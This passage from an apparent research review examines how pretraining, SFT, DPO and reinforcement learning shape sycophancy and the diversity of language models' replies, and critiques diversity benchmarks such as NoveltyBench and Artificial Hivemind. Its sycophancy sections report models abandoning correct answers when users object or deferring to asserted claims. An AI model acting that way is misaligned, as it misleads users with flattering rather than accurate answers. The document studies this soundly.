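The real models became much firmer with training. The typical gap between a model's first and second choices grew by a factor of about 2 to 20 from the base model to its later versions, depending on the model and the questions. Accuracy rose much less, by a few points on three question sets and by up to 17 points on the fourth. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correctly answered questions into five equal groups by gap and compared models at similar gaps. Within a model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between groups, while the gap grew several-fold. The flip rate therefore depended mostly on how firm the model already was.

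### Deference in base models and capitulation after tuning

The base models in all five families moved towards a claim in the prompt, and how far they moved depended on its source. A professor moved them more than a stranger described as almost always wrong, and an insistent user moved them more than the professor did. Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and found that the direction was the same in a base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Later training often changed the size of these effects but rarely their order.

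Much of this deference may be repetition. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as this bare mention, and a claim from the professor or the user added only about one unit of push. A base model also predicts how a text will continue, with no user to please, and a text that begins by asserting that the answer is B probably often goes on to give B. Giving a professor's claim extra weight may even be sensible, because a professor is more likely to be right.

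Training after the base stage affected the families differently. After it, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral gave the professor and the user two to four units more push than a bare mention. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, which share a base model, stayed close to that model's starting point.

The results changed when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or another answer. Only three base models could do this test, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter. These three gave up at most 20% of their right answers in every group of questions, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more in its least firm group. The released models gave up more than half of their right answers in their least firm group and between 6% and 52% in their firmest. At similar gaps, every tuned checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its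 base model did.

This capitulation was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was highest at that stage, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2 it grew at SFT, DPO and the final stage. So the effect of preference tuning on capitulation depends on the recipe, much as in the stage-by-stage scores of *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

The claim that capitulation arises after the base stage holds best when the user objects without naming an alternative, because naming one weakens the contrast with base models. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", tuned checkpoints switched to the named answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on all its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. But Llama 3.1's base model also switched about half the time, however firm its answer,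 and Qwen2.5's released model switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model.

That distinction helps to explain an apparent contradiction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that base models dropped right answers *more* often than their SFT versions. But all of its rebuttals named an alternative, and half of them came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer. For the other half, the base models received plain text ending with the label "Revised Answer:", which suggests that a changed answer follows. Yao and colleagues instead prompted base models with the chat templates of their descendants. They also ran every checkpoint without a template and found that the format neither created nor removed the effects on single questions.

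Size made less difference than training, at least for claims in the prompt. Base models with up to 72 billion parameters were hardly firmer than small ones, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the tuned 8-billion-parameter version. However, larger models gave the professor more weight relative to the user. All these measurements concern the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, so a model that reasons before it answers could behave differently.

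### The earlier studies that disagree

Studies have placed the origin of sycophancy at every stage of training, and Yao and colleagues summarise several of them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. That year the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the Perez tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's models. The base models were at most very slightly sycophantic, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

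Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between studies arises because they measure different behaviours. Base models already agree with claims in the prompt, while giving in to pushback during a conversation appears later in training. This explains why a study of opinions in a prompt and a study of pushback can reach opposite conclusions. It does not explain why Perez and colleagues disagree with nostalgebraist, since both used questions about opinions stated in the prompt. Yao and colleagues also tested only factual questions.

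Results from the newer base models support the Perez side of that dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that they agreed with the user 67% to 78% of the time on the questions about language research. One possible reason is that recent base models such as Olmo 3 were pretrained partly on assistant-style text, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference from OpenAI's older models.

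The 2026 studies also conflict, according to the same summary. Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models barely give in to cues and that later tuning makes them susceptible. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. Yao and colleagues tested much the same behaviour and measured far lower rates for most of their base models. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation grew mainly at the preference stage. This differs from both Tülu 3, where capitulation fell at that stage, and OLMo 2, where it was already present after SFT.

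Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a sycophancy direction very early in Olmo 3's pretraining, and it persisted in the finished model. This is consistent with deference in base models but does not show that base models behave sycophantically, because a text predictor has to represent flattery to predict what a flatterer will write.

These results are consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which allows preference tuning to make agreement either more or less common. The theory would be in doubt if the rewards clearly favoured agreement and an accurately optimised model still became less agreeable, but neither of the two stage-by-stage studies measured the rewards. The results count against a broader claim that people often attach to the theory, that preference tuning causes most sycophancy.

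### How much variety each stage removes

Early work on variety also focused on preference tuning. According to a review by Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF reduced the variety of replies both to the same prompt and across prompts. Later studies attributed the loss to DPO for stories, to the reward stage for creative work in general, and to SFT for reasoning. These studies used different models and training data, so their results could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the data.

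Karouzos and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that start from the same base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The RL-Zero models went through reinforcement learning only. Semantic diversity is the average distance in meaning between replies to the same prompt. The table shows how much it changed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Each figure is an average over 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories.

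| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods but lost variety at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss happened at SFT, so DPO removed little more. Instruct had more variety left after SFT and lost much of it at DPO. Both ended with about a third of the base model's variety.

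Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's SFT, not from the base model. The 38% loss at SFT in the table is therefore the net result of two steps. Variety fell to 38% of the original level in the first SFT stage, then recovered to 62% when the developers trained the model on different data, so SFT can evidently restore variety as well as remove it.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first drop to the source of the Think data, roughly 2.3 million examples written by two language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If each teacher usually answers a question in one or two ways, a student that imitates both learns perhaps three or four ways at most. The data for Instruct came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both sets of teachers had been through post-training and had probably lost some variety. The student could inherit that loss, as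 it could inherit a habit of agreeing.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and added other material, such as examples of calling software functions, so the number of teachers was not the only difference. A much better test would be to train several copies of one base model on the same prompts, with replies from two, five or ten teachers.

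Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reduce the variety of a model's replies even when the replies it learns from are varied. Dierking and colleagues point out that if the training data contain one target reply per prompt, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that reply with probability 1. A model that fitted its examples perfectly would therefore have no variety left on those prompts. Real training stops well short of this, and how much variety is lost on new prompts has to be measured.

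The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, although their training had no KL penalty. The tilt formula predicts a collapse without that penalty, and the models stopped far short of it. They also improved much less than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right on a single attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, Think 93% and Instruct 80%. A model that has changed little has had less chance to lose variety, so RL-Zero's high retention is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless.

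The models lost the most diversity on tasks where variety seems most useful. Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics and values. On short stories, Think and Instruct each lost 63%, and the number of effectively different kinds in a set of 16 stories fell from about 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Their wording became more varied even though the stories became more similar.

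### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Losing variety is sometimes an improvement. A base model that gives eight wrong answers to a mathematics problem will probably make several different mistakes, and a better model won't make them. To estimate how much of the loss came from eliminating wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all 16 replies, then among only the correct ones.

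Suppose diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all replies and from 0.20 to 0.08 among correct replies. The drops are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the loss remains when wrong answers are set aside, and the other 40% comes from removing errors.

The measured share of lost variety that persisted among correct replies differed widely between tests. It was 83% on a test of following exact formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The choice of test can therefore affect whether post-training appears to remove mostly mistakes or mostly acceptable replies.

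The comparison is imperfect because the base model had fewer correct replies to compare. On GSM8K it got about 8.5 of 16 right, and the tuned models about 15. The calculation also left out prompts with fewer than two correct replies, which excluded problems the base model seldom solved, so the two averages cover somewhat different problems. The method can't be used for stories or moral questions because they have no list of correct answers.

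Majority voting, a common technique that collects many answers from a model and takes the most frequent one, helps less when the model's correct answers are less varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model with a Think model that answered without written reasoning. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 percentage points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

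### One-sided training under different methods

The Olmo 3 versions differ in both their data and their training history, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single method. Dierking and colleagues had more control over the data in their one-sided training runs. For each model and method, they trained 12 separate copies, one towards each side of six cultural dimensions, and saved checkpoints during training.

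They use the term "default collapse" for the trained side's growing dominance in replies to neutral prompts. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all of the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, even when the starting model had leaned the other way. The models learned only from multiple-choice questions, but their written answers moved towards the trained side too.

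Some checkpoints no longer picked the opposing answer from a list but could still argue for it in their own words when told to. This ability also declined with more training. In only a small share of the failures on multiple-choice questions had the model recognised the answer but refused to give it.

The narrow default and the inability to leave it seem to be separable. The final Llama 3.1 checkpoints could hardly follow or recognise the opposing side. After brief training to match answers to points of view, both abilities returned to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The prompts for the two tasks were worded alike, so some of this recovery may be transfer between them.

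SFT, DPO and RLHF all caused default collapse, but these experiments don't show which causes the most. They used DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama 3.1, and had no common scale for the strength of training. The training data were also deliberately one-sided, whereas a commercial model learns from many kinds of examples at once.

### Agreement and variety in the same checkpoints

Both sets of stage-by-stage results include the Instruct version of Olmo 3, so the two changes can be compared in one model. At SFT, semantic diversity fell to 62% of the base level, and the social sycophancy score rose by 31 points. After SFT, large changes in diversity and sycophancy no longer occurred at the same stage. DPO removed another 23% of the base model's diversity but raised the opinion score by only 2.2 points and the social score by 4.0. The last stage removed 5% of the diversity, while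 the opinion score rose by 11.7 points and the social score fell by about one.

The two research teams used different prompts, so the loss of variety on the sycophancy tests could have followed a different pattern across the training stages. But if a general loss of variety were the main cause of this model's sycophancy, DPO should have raised the opinion score more than the final stage did.

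## Measuring the spread of replies within and across prompts

A model can seem to gain or lose variety in training, depending on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues found that the lexical diversity of short stories (the variety of their wording) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Olmo 3 Think, while the average distance in meaning between the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Drawing the replies

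To measure spread within a prompt, a tester fixes the prompt, system prompt, temperature and other sampling settings, then draws K replies, each in a fresh conversation. The tester then converts each reply into a form a program can compare, such as its word sequences, a label for its main idea, or an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning). A formula reduces the K replies to one number, which the tester averages over many prompts. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each of about 500 prompts for most tasks. They removed Think's written reasoning before measuring spread, so their results concern only the final answers.

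Measuring spread across prompts requires comparing replies to different prompts, because a measure calculated separately for each prompt can miss phrases that a model repeats across them. A model could write ten quite different poems about the sea and still use the same phrases in its poems on every other subject. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open models, one poem per model for each of 70,680 prompts. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, and no other model did so in more than 2%. Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

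### Wording, meaning and contradiction

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is the lexical measure in the Olmo 3 comparison. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. The simplest lexical measure divides the number of distinct n-grams in a set of replies by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" together have eight words, five of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.63. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like water" have nine words, all distinct, for a ratio of 1, although both compare time to running water. Lexical measures therefore rise when replies paraphrase the same idea, and rise too little when a new idea appears in a familiar sentence.

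Longer texts repeat more words, so EAD replaces the total with the number of distinct n-grams expected from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T)),

where U is the number of distinct n-grams and T the total. Karouzos and colleagues average the results for n from 1 to 5. The correction is small for replies of ordinary length. With V = 50,000 and T = 4,000, the expected number is 3,844, only 4% below the total. Real text repeats common words far more than random draws would, so long replies can still get lower scores than short ones. EAD also pools all the replies, so a model that repeats itself *within* a story loses points even if its stories have nothing in common. Such repetition may explain part of the base model's low score of 0.23.

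Mean pairwise embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies (120 pairs for 16 replies). A value near 0 means the embeddings are almost the same, and a value near 1 means they are unrelated. Embeddings handle paraphrases better than n-grams, but they also reflect topic, format and style, which replies to the same prompt tend to share even when their ideas differ. Some important differences barely change the embedding, such as a different final number in two otherwise identical solutions to a mathematics problem.

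A contradiction score can detect that kind of difference. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of replies, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment and average the result over both orders. The score is one minus the mean over all pairs. A score of 0 means the replies entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything above 1 means they contradict one another on balance. When they made Olmo 3 Think solve school mathematics problems without its written reasoning, the embedding distance barely changed (0.051 to 0.052), but the contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Accuracy also fell, and they attribute the higher score to a wider range of wrong answers.

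Contradiction between replies does not always indicate healthy variety. On contested topics, Think's replies contradicted one another on balance even though their embeddings had converged, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was incoherent. Because the inference model was built for single sentences, they compared the first sentence of one reply with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. One extra sentence at the start of a reply can misalign every later comparison.

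The Vendi score converts the cosine similarities into an effective number of different replies. The similarities go into a K × K table, and dividing the table by K gives it eigenvalues λᵢ that add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

which is 1 when all the embeddings are identical and K when every pair has a similarity of zero. For two replies with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75.

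The Vendi score does not always match the number of groups among the replies. If each of 16 replies has a similarity of 0.8 to every other, one eigenvalue is 0.8125 and the other fifteen are 0.0125, which gives a score of 2.7 although there are no groups. Think's stories had an average similarity of 0.80 and a Vendi score of about 2.6, so the score does not show that they fell into two or three kinds. The Vendi score also uses the same similarities as the embedding distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

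*GENIE* (2026) compared several existing measures of creativity, diversity and novelty on creative writing. It concluded that they either capture properties irrelevant to the question or change when someone merely rewords the text.

### Counting ideas

A more direct method is to label the idea in each reply and count the labels. If pᵢ is the share of replies with idea i, the entropy of the shares is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would have the same entropy.

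Suppose a model is asked ten times for a metaphor about time, and eight replies compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a fire. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, so the effective number of metaphors is e^0.639, or about 1.9. It would be 2.0 if five replies used the river and five the thief.

| | Split 8, 1, 1 | Split 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 3 | 2 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 1.9 | 2.0 |
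| Effective number, from collisions | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Largest share | 80% | 50% |

The entropy figures almost match, but users of the first model nearly always get a river. A plain count of distinct ideas even ranks the first model as more varied. The collision version is 1 / Σ pᵢ², where the sum is the probability that two independent replies have the same idea. It gives less weight to rare ideas and separates these two cases better. No single figure describes the shape of a distribution, though, so the largest share should always appear beside the effective number.

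Real replies can have much the same shape as the first column. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label what each of 750 replies, from 15 models, compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, because 132 replies offered several metaphors and each counted separately. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was only 1.86.

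The result also depends on how finely the labeller divides the ideas. Calling four of the eight rivers "streams" would raise the effective number in the first column from 1.9 to 3.3. The labels also have to suit the question. If a model praised a bad essay in ten original ways, labelling the ideas might show high variety, but someone studying sycophancy needs to label the verdicts, which would all be the same. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measures, which can show that replies have become more alike but not which points of view have disappeared.

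### What distorts the results

The number of distinct ideas found grows with the number of replies sampled. If a model's replies express three ideas with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, five replies contain 1.8 distinct ideas on average, ten contain 2.3, and a hundred almost certainly contain all three. An idea that occurs once in a thousand replies would probably not appear even in a hundred. Comparisons between models should therefore use equal numbers of replies. Mean pairwise distance does not rise with sample size like this, though it is noisy in small samples.

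Sample size complicates the comparison between models' poems and people's. For each model, Matthews and Hamilton counted how many poems each word appeared in. The most common 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of these appearances, against 25% in a collection of published human poems. But the human collection has 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% is a longer list and covers more of the text, which probably explains some of the gap. Matthews and Hamilton also point out that published poets are at the high end of human ability. The large samples of model poems did reveal a long tail that small ones would have missed. Even Qwen3 4B, which had the smallest rhyming vocabulary, rhymed 3,794 different words.

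Length affects measures of meaning as well as wording, because a longer reply has more room to be unusual. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far descriptions of alien creatures depart from life on Earth, and models' descriptions departed further than people's on every feature. According to the paper, the scores mix originality with elaboration, and writing takes people more time and effort than it takes a model. The benchmark also measures novelty rather than spread, so a model that described the same bizarre creature every time could get a high score.

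A combined score can hide that difference. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), which tests designs for user interfaces, has a "diversity" score that weights originality at 0.9 and what it calls creative range at only 0.1. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score but came 15th for creative range, with 0.47. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second for creative range, with 0.63.

Spreads measured at different temperatures can't be compared. Refusals can lower the measured spread, because a model that always refuses has none, or raise it, because occasional refusals look like an extra idea. If a model tells the same joke seven times out of ten and refuses the other three, its effective number of ideas is 1.8, although it told only one joke. Matthews and Hamilton dropped a prompt for every model if any model refused it or gave unusable text. This keeps the comparison fair, but it could leave out sensitive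 subjects.

Bad text often scores as varied when a program counts distinct words, because the program counts malformed words as vocabulary. When Matthews and Hamilton searched for words that only one family of models used, GPT-OSS's list included "eting" and "oes", fragments of "fle-eting" and "ech-oes". Olmo's included "donsystem", apparently because the model had sampled the token "system" in place of the apostrophe in "don't".

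One remedy is to measure variety only among acceptable replies, as Karouzos and colleagues did with correct answers. Filtering leaves some models with fewer replies than others, so any count of ideas must use the same number of replies from each model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) recommends reporting correctness and invalid outputs beside the number of distinct solutions. That seems preferable to filtering alone because it shows readers how many replies the filter removed.

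### NoveltyBench

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, combine a count of different replies with a quality score. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied typicality bias.) Their test has 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of these, including requests to roll an imaginary die, name an African capital or tell a riddle. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT, from which GPT-4o selected prompts that allow many good answers. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

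Two replies count as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with a new plot counts as different, but one that only changes the names does not. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. A program then sorts the ten replies into groups by comparing each one with a randomly chosen member of each existing group. The reply joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the model's "distinct" score.

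The classifier agreed with the human label on 79% of the 100 remaining pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. Errors this frequent could narrow the range of scores. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent replies one time in five, with independent errors, ten equivalent replies would form about 2.0 groups on average instead of one. If it wrongly merged different replies equally often, ten different replies would form about 5.5 groups instead of ten. Actual scores run from 1.76 to 6.74, so the errors cannot be quite that common and independent, but the models probably differ more than their scores do.

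The second score, utility, imagines a user who reads the first reply and, after each reply, asks for another with probability p = 0.8. A reply adds its quality uᵢ, from 1 to 10, only if it starts a new group:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ,

where k is the number of replies and the sum covers only those that start a group. A model that gave one perfect reply ten times would score 2.2 out of 10.

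| Model | Distinct replies out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B was the most varied of the 20 models but less useful than GPT-4o, because many of its replies were poor. Smaller models were often more varied than larger ones from the same family, but GPT-4o was more varied than GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 405B (3.20) was more varied than Llama 3.3 70B (2.49).

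These figures are old. In August 2025, the NoveltyBench leaderboard still listed the same 20 models, with results from March 2025. Its distinct scores are all 1.00 higher than the paper's. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, an independent rerun in a collection of tests that the UK government publishes, supports the paper's scores. In December 2025, it gave GPT-4o mini a distinct score of 2.62, against 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the leaderboard. Its utility score was higher than the paper's (3.55 against 3.11), but it used a different reward model to judge quality. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) still uses the original figures to compare benchmarks.

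*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) objects that NoveltyBench's prompts are deliberately simple and often get short replies with little room to vary. The objection applies more to the die rolls than to the requests for stories, but it is a reason not to assume that the scores also hold for long documents.

Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, to provide a human reference. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the replies that the paper prints. The eight worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more. They are a good comparison for a model that answers many users, but a poor one for a model that is supposed to act like one consistent adviser, since a single person asked eight times would probably name the same car, as Zhang and colleagues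 acknowledge. Some prompts also have a better target than human behaviour, such as equal odds for every number when the prompt asks for a die roll. Five of the eight human rolls of a 20-sided die were 17 or higher, though a fair die lands that high only one time in five. GPT-4o's five printed rolls all fell between 13 and 17.

### Models that vary more than people

Judging whether a low score means that a model is too uniform requires a target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio R of 1 means equal spread, 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people, and a ratio below 1 means the model is *over-dispersed*, or more varied than the people.

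In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a question from one of three large opinion surveys and a description of a demographic group, then read the probability of each answer directly. The human figure is the proportion of pairs of respondents from that group who agreed. If 60 of 100 people say yes, that proportion is (60 × 59 + 40 × 39) / (100 × 99), or about 0.52. A model that says yes 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so R is 0.82 / 0.52, or about 1.6. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-4B had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. Qwen3.5-2B was the closest to 1.

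The results were different for programs. Two programs are almost never identical, so the team scored their similarity from 0 to 1 by how many edits it would take to turn one program's structure into the other's. R is the average similarity among a model's programs divided by the average similarity among people's programs. Median R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones, even though Qwen3.5-4B's survey answers were too uniform.

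Incorrect programs may explain some of the over-dispersion. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python, and there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. One model's median also covers only 986 of the 2,647 problems. Comparing only the models' correct programs with people's would show whether the extra variety was useful. The survey results do not have this problem with incorrect answers, since every answer on the list was valid.

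Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most √KL(human ‖ model), where KL is the divergence between the human and model distributions. At a divergence of 0.01 the difference is at most 0.1, so a model that closely imitates people's answers must also have about the right spread. But a model can have the right spread and still answer differently from people. For example, if 80% of people answer yes to a question and 80% of the model's answers are no, R is exactly 1.

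## Whether different models give the same replies

Two models can both have narrow reply distributions but concentrate on different replies. If model A expresses idea i with probability aᵢ and model B with probability bᵢ, one reply from each will share an idea with probability Σ aᵢbᵢ. Suppose A compares time to a river 80% of the time, to a thief 10% and to a fire 10%. If B has the same distribution, a reply from A and a reply from B match 66% of the time, as often as two replies from A. If B instead uses the thief 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the replies match only 17% of the time, though B is as repetitive as A. Consulting both models to get a wider range of ideas therefore helps a lot in the second case but not at all in the first.

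### The Artificial Hivemind results

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues made the best-known claim that models resemble the first case. They collected 26,000 open-ended English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models and used 100 in their main test. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The team then measured the average cosine similarity between the replies' embeddings.

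When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models produced identical text.

The averages don't support the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which describes repetition within models and "even stronger" homogeneity across them. With enough replies, the average similarity between two models can exceed the lower of their internal averages, as Jiang and colleagues sometimes found, but not the higher. For example, if model A gives a river 60% of the time and a thief 40%, its replies match each other 52% of the time. If model B always gives a river, its replies match A's 60% of the time and each other every time.

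They also took all 1,250 replies to a request, found the 50 most alike, and counted how many models wrote them. The average was about 8. If every model had its own distinctive replies, the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2026 reanalysis disputes much of the paper, calculate that 50 replies drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The replies are therefore far from completely mixed, but nobody knows what count 25 genuinely different writers would produce.

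### Why unrelated prompts are too easy a baseline

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of replies to different prompts, which typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible replies to the *same* prompt, including two written by people, will be more alike than that, because they share a subject, a language and usually a format.

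Schaeffer and colleagues used a harder baseline, pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas. The original team gave them the replies of 43 models to 50 of the prompts. To sort the replies by idea, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in 100 replies to each of 15 prompts, and they used a clustering program to group the replies to all 50 prompts by their embeddings. Clustering is partly circular here because it uses the same embeddings to form the groups and to measure similarity, but the two methods gave much the same median similarity.

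| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustered) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

So a metaphor about a river and one about a thief can easily have a similarity above 0.7, and sometimes above 0.8. The lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about what one would expect if those models never had the same idea. Similarity is also a mediocre way to tell whether a single pair of replies shares an idea. A pair with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

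The harder baseline explains only part of the effect, since same-prompt pairs still exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this remaining effect as real. The 61% figure comes from a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and it was at least as high with ordinary sampling.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size. Even if every pair with a shared idea scored above 0.8, between 43% and 52% of all pairs would have to share an idea to bring the overall figure up to 61%. For comparison, if replies were split evenly between two ideas, half of all pairs would share one. This estimate assumes that pairs with different ideas score similarly in both sets of replies, and it does not separate matches within a model from matches between models. But it suggests that replies to a typical prompt are concentrated on a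 few ideas, although the published similarity scores exaggerate the concentration.

The baseline consists of replies by models, so if all models share a style, that style could make even their different ideas look alike. Style alone adds almost nothing to similarity when the subjects differ. Replies to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. Style might still matter when the subject is the same, but testing this would require human replies.

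### The metaphors about time

Jiang and colleagues illustrated their case with the request "Write a metaphor about time". In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the replies "form just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on their 750 labelled metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. They also had 2,150 of the original team's replies labelled in the same way. Those replies came from 43 open-weight models, a different set from the 25 models behind the published picture.

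| Replies | Number | Mention a river | Mention a weaver or tapestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newer models, all replies | 750 | 80.5% | 13.6% |
| 15 newer models, one metaphor only | 617 | 85.1% | 3.9% |
| 43 original models, all replies | 2,150 | 90.2% | 3.3% |
| 43 original models, one metaphor only | 1,995 | 92.0% | 0.7% |

One metaphor dominates, and the many others are all rare. In the original replies, the thief came second with 4.5%, ahead of the weaver. The list of metaphors is long in large part because one model, Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview, answered with brainstorms. Its 50 replies contained 66 of the 144 different comparisons that the labeller found.

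The labels are better evidence than the cluster counts, which vary with the clustering method and its settings. On the original replies, one method found more than 40 clusters, another found 5 and a third found 4. With samples of 750 replies, the second and third methods found between 1 and 3, and coarse settings could produce exactly 2. The labels are easier to check, because anyone can read a reply and see whether it mentions a river. A second instance of the labelling model read 100 replies from each set without seeing the first instance's labels. The main comparison it identified was among those the first instance had recorded for all 100 of the newer replies and 96 of the originals.

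The correction removes the second cluster, but it hardly makes the models look more inventive. Of the original replies with a single metaphor, 92% use a river, so two drawn at random will both use a river about 85% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the description of this concentration's shape and the conclusions that Jiang and colleagues drew from it, but not the concentration itself.

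The models' replies are also unusually similar when the subject is time, so a reader who saw only those metaphors would greatly overestimate how often the models use the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 newer models for metaphors about eleven other subjects and had Claude Fable 5 label 100 replies on each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the replies about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature. Two replies about nature would therefore both use the most common idea only about 5% of the time.

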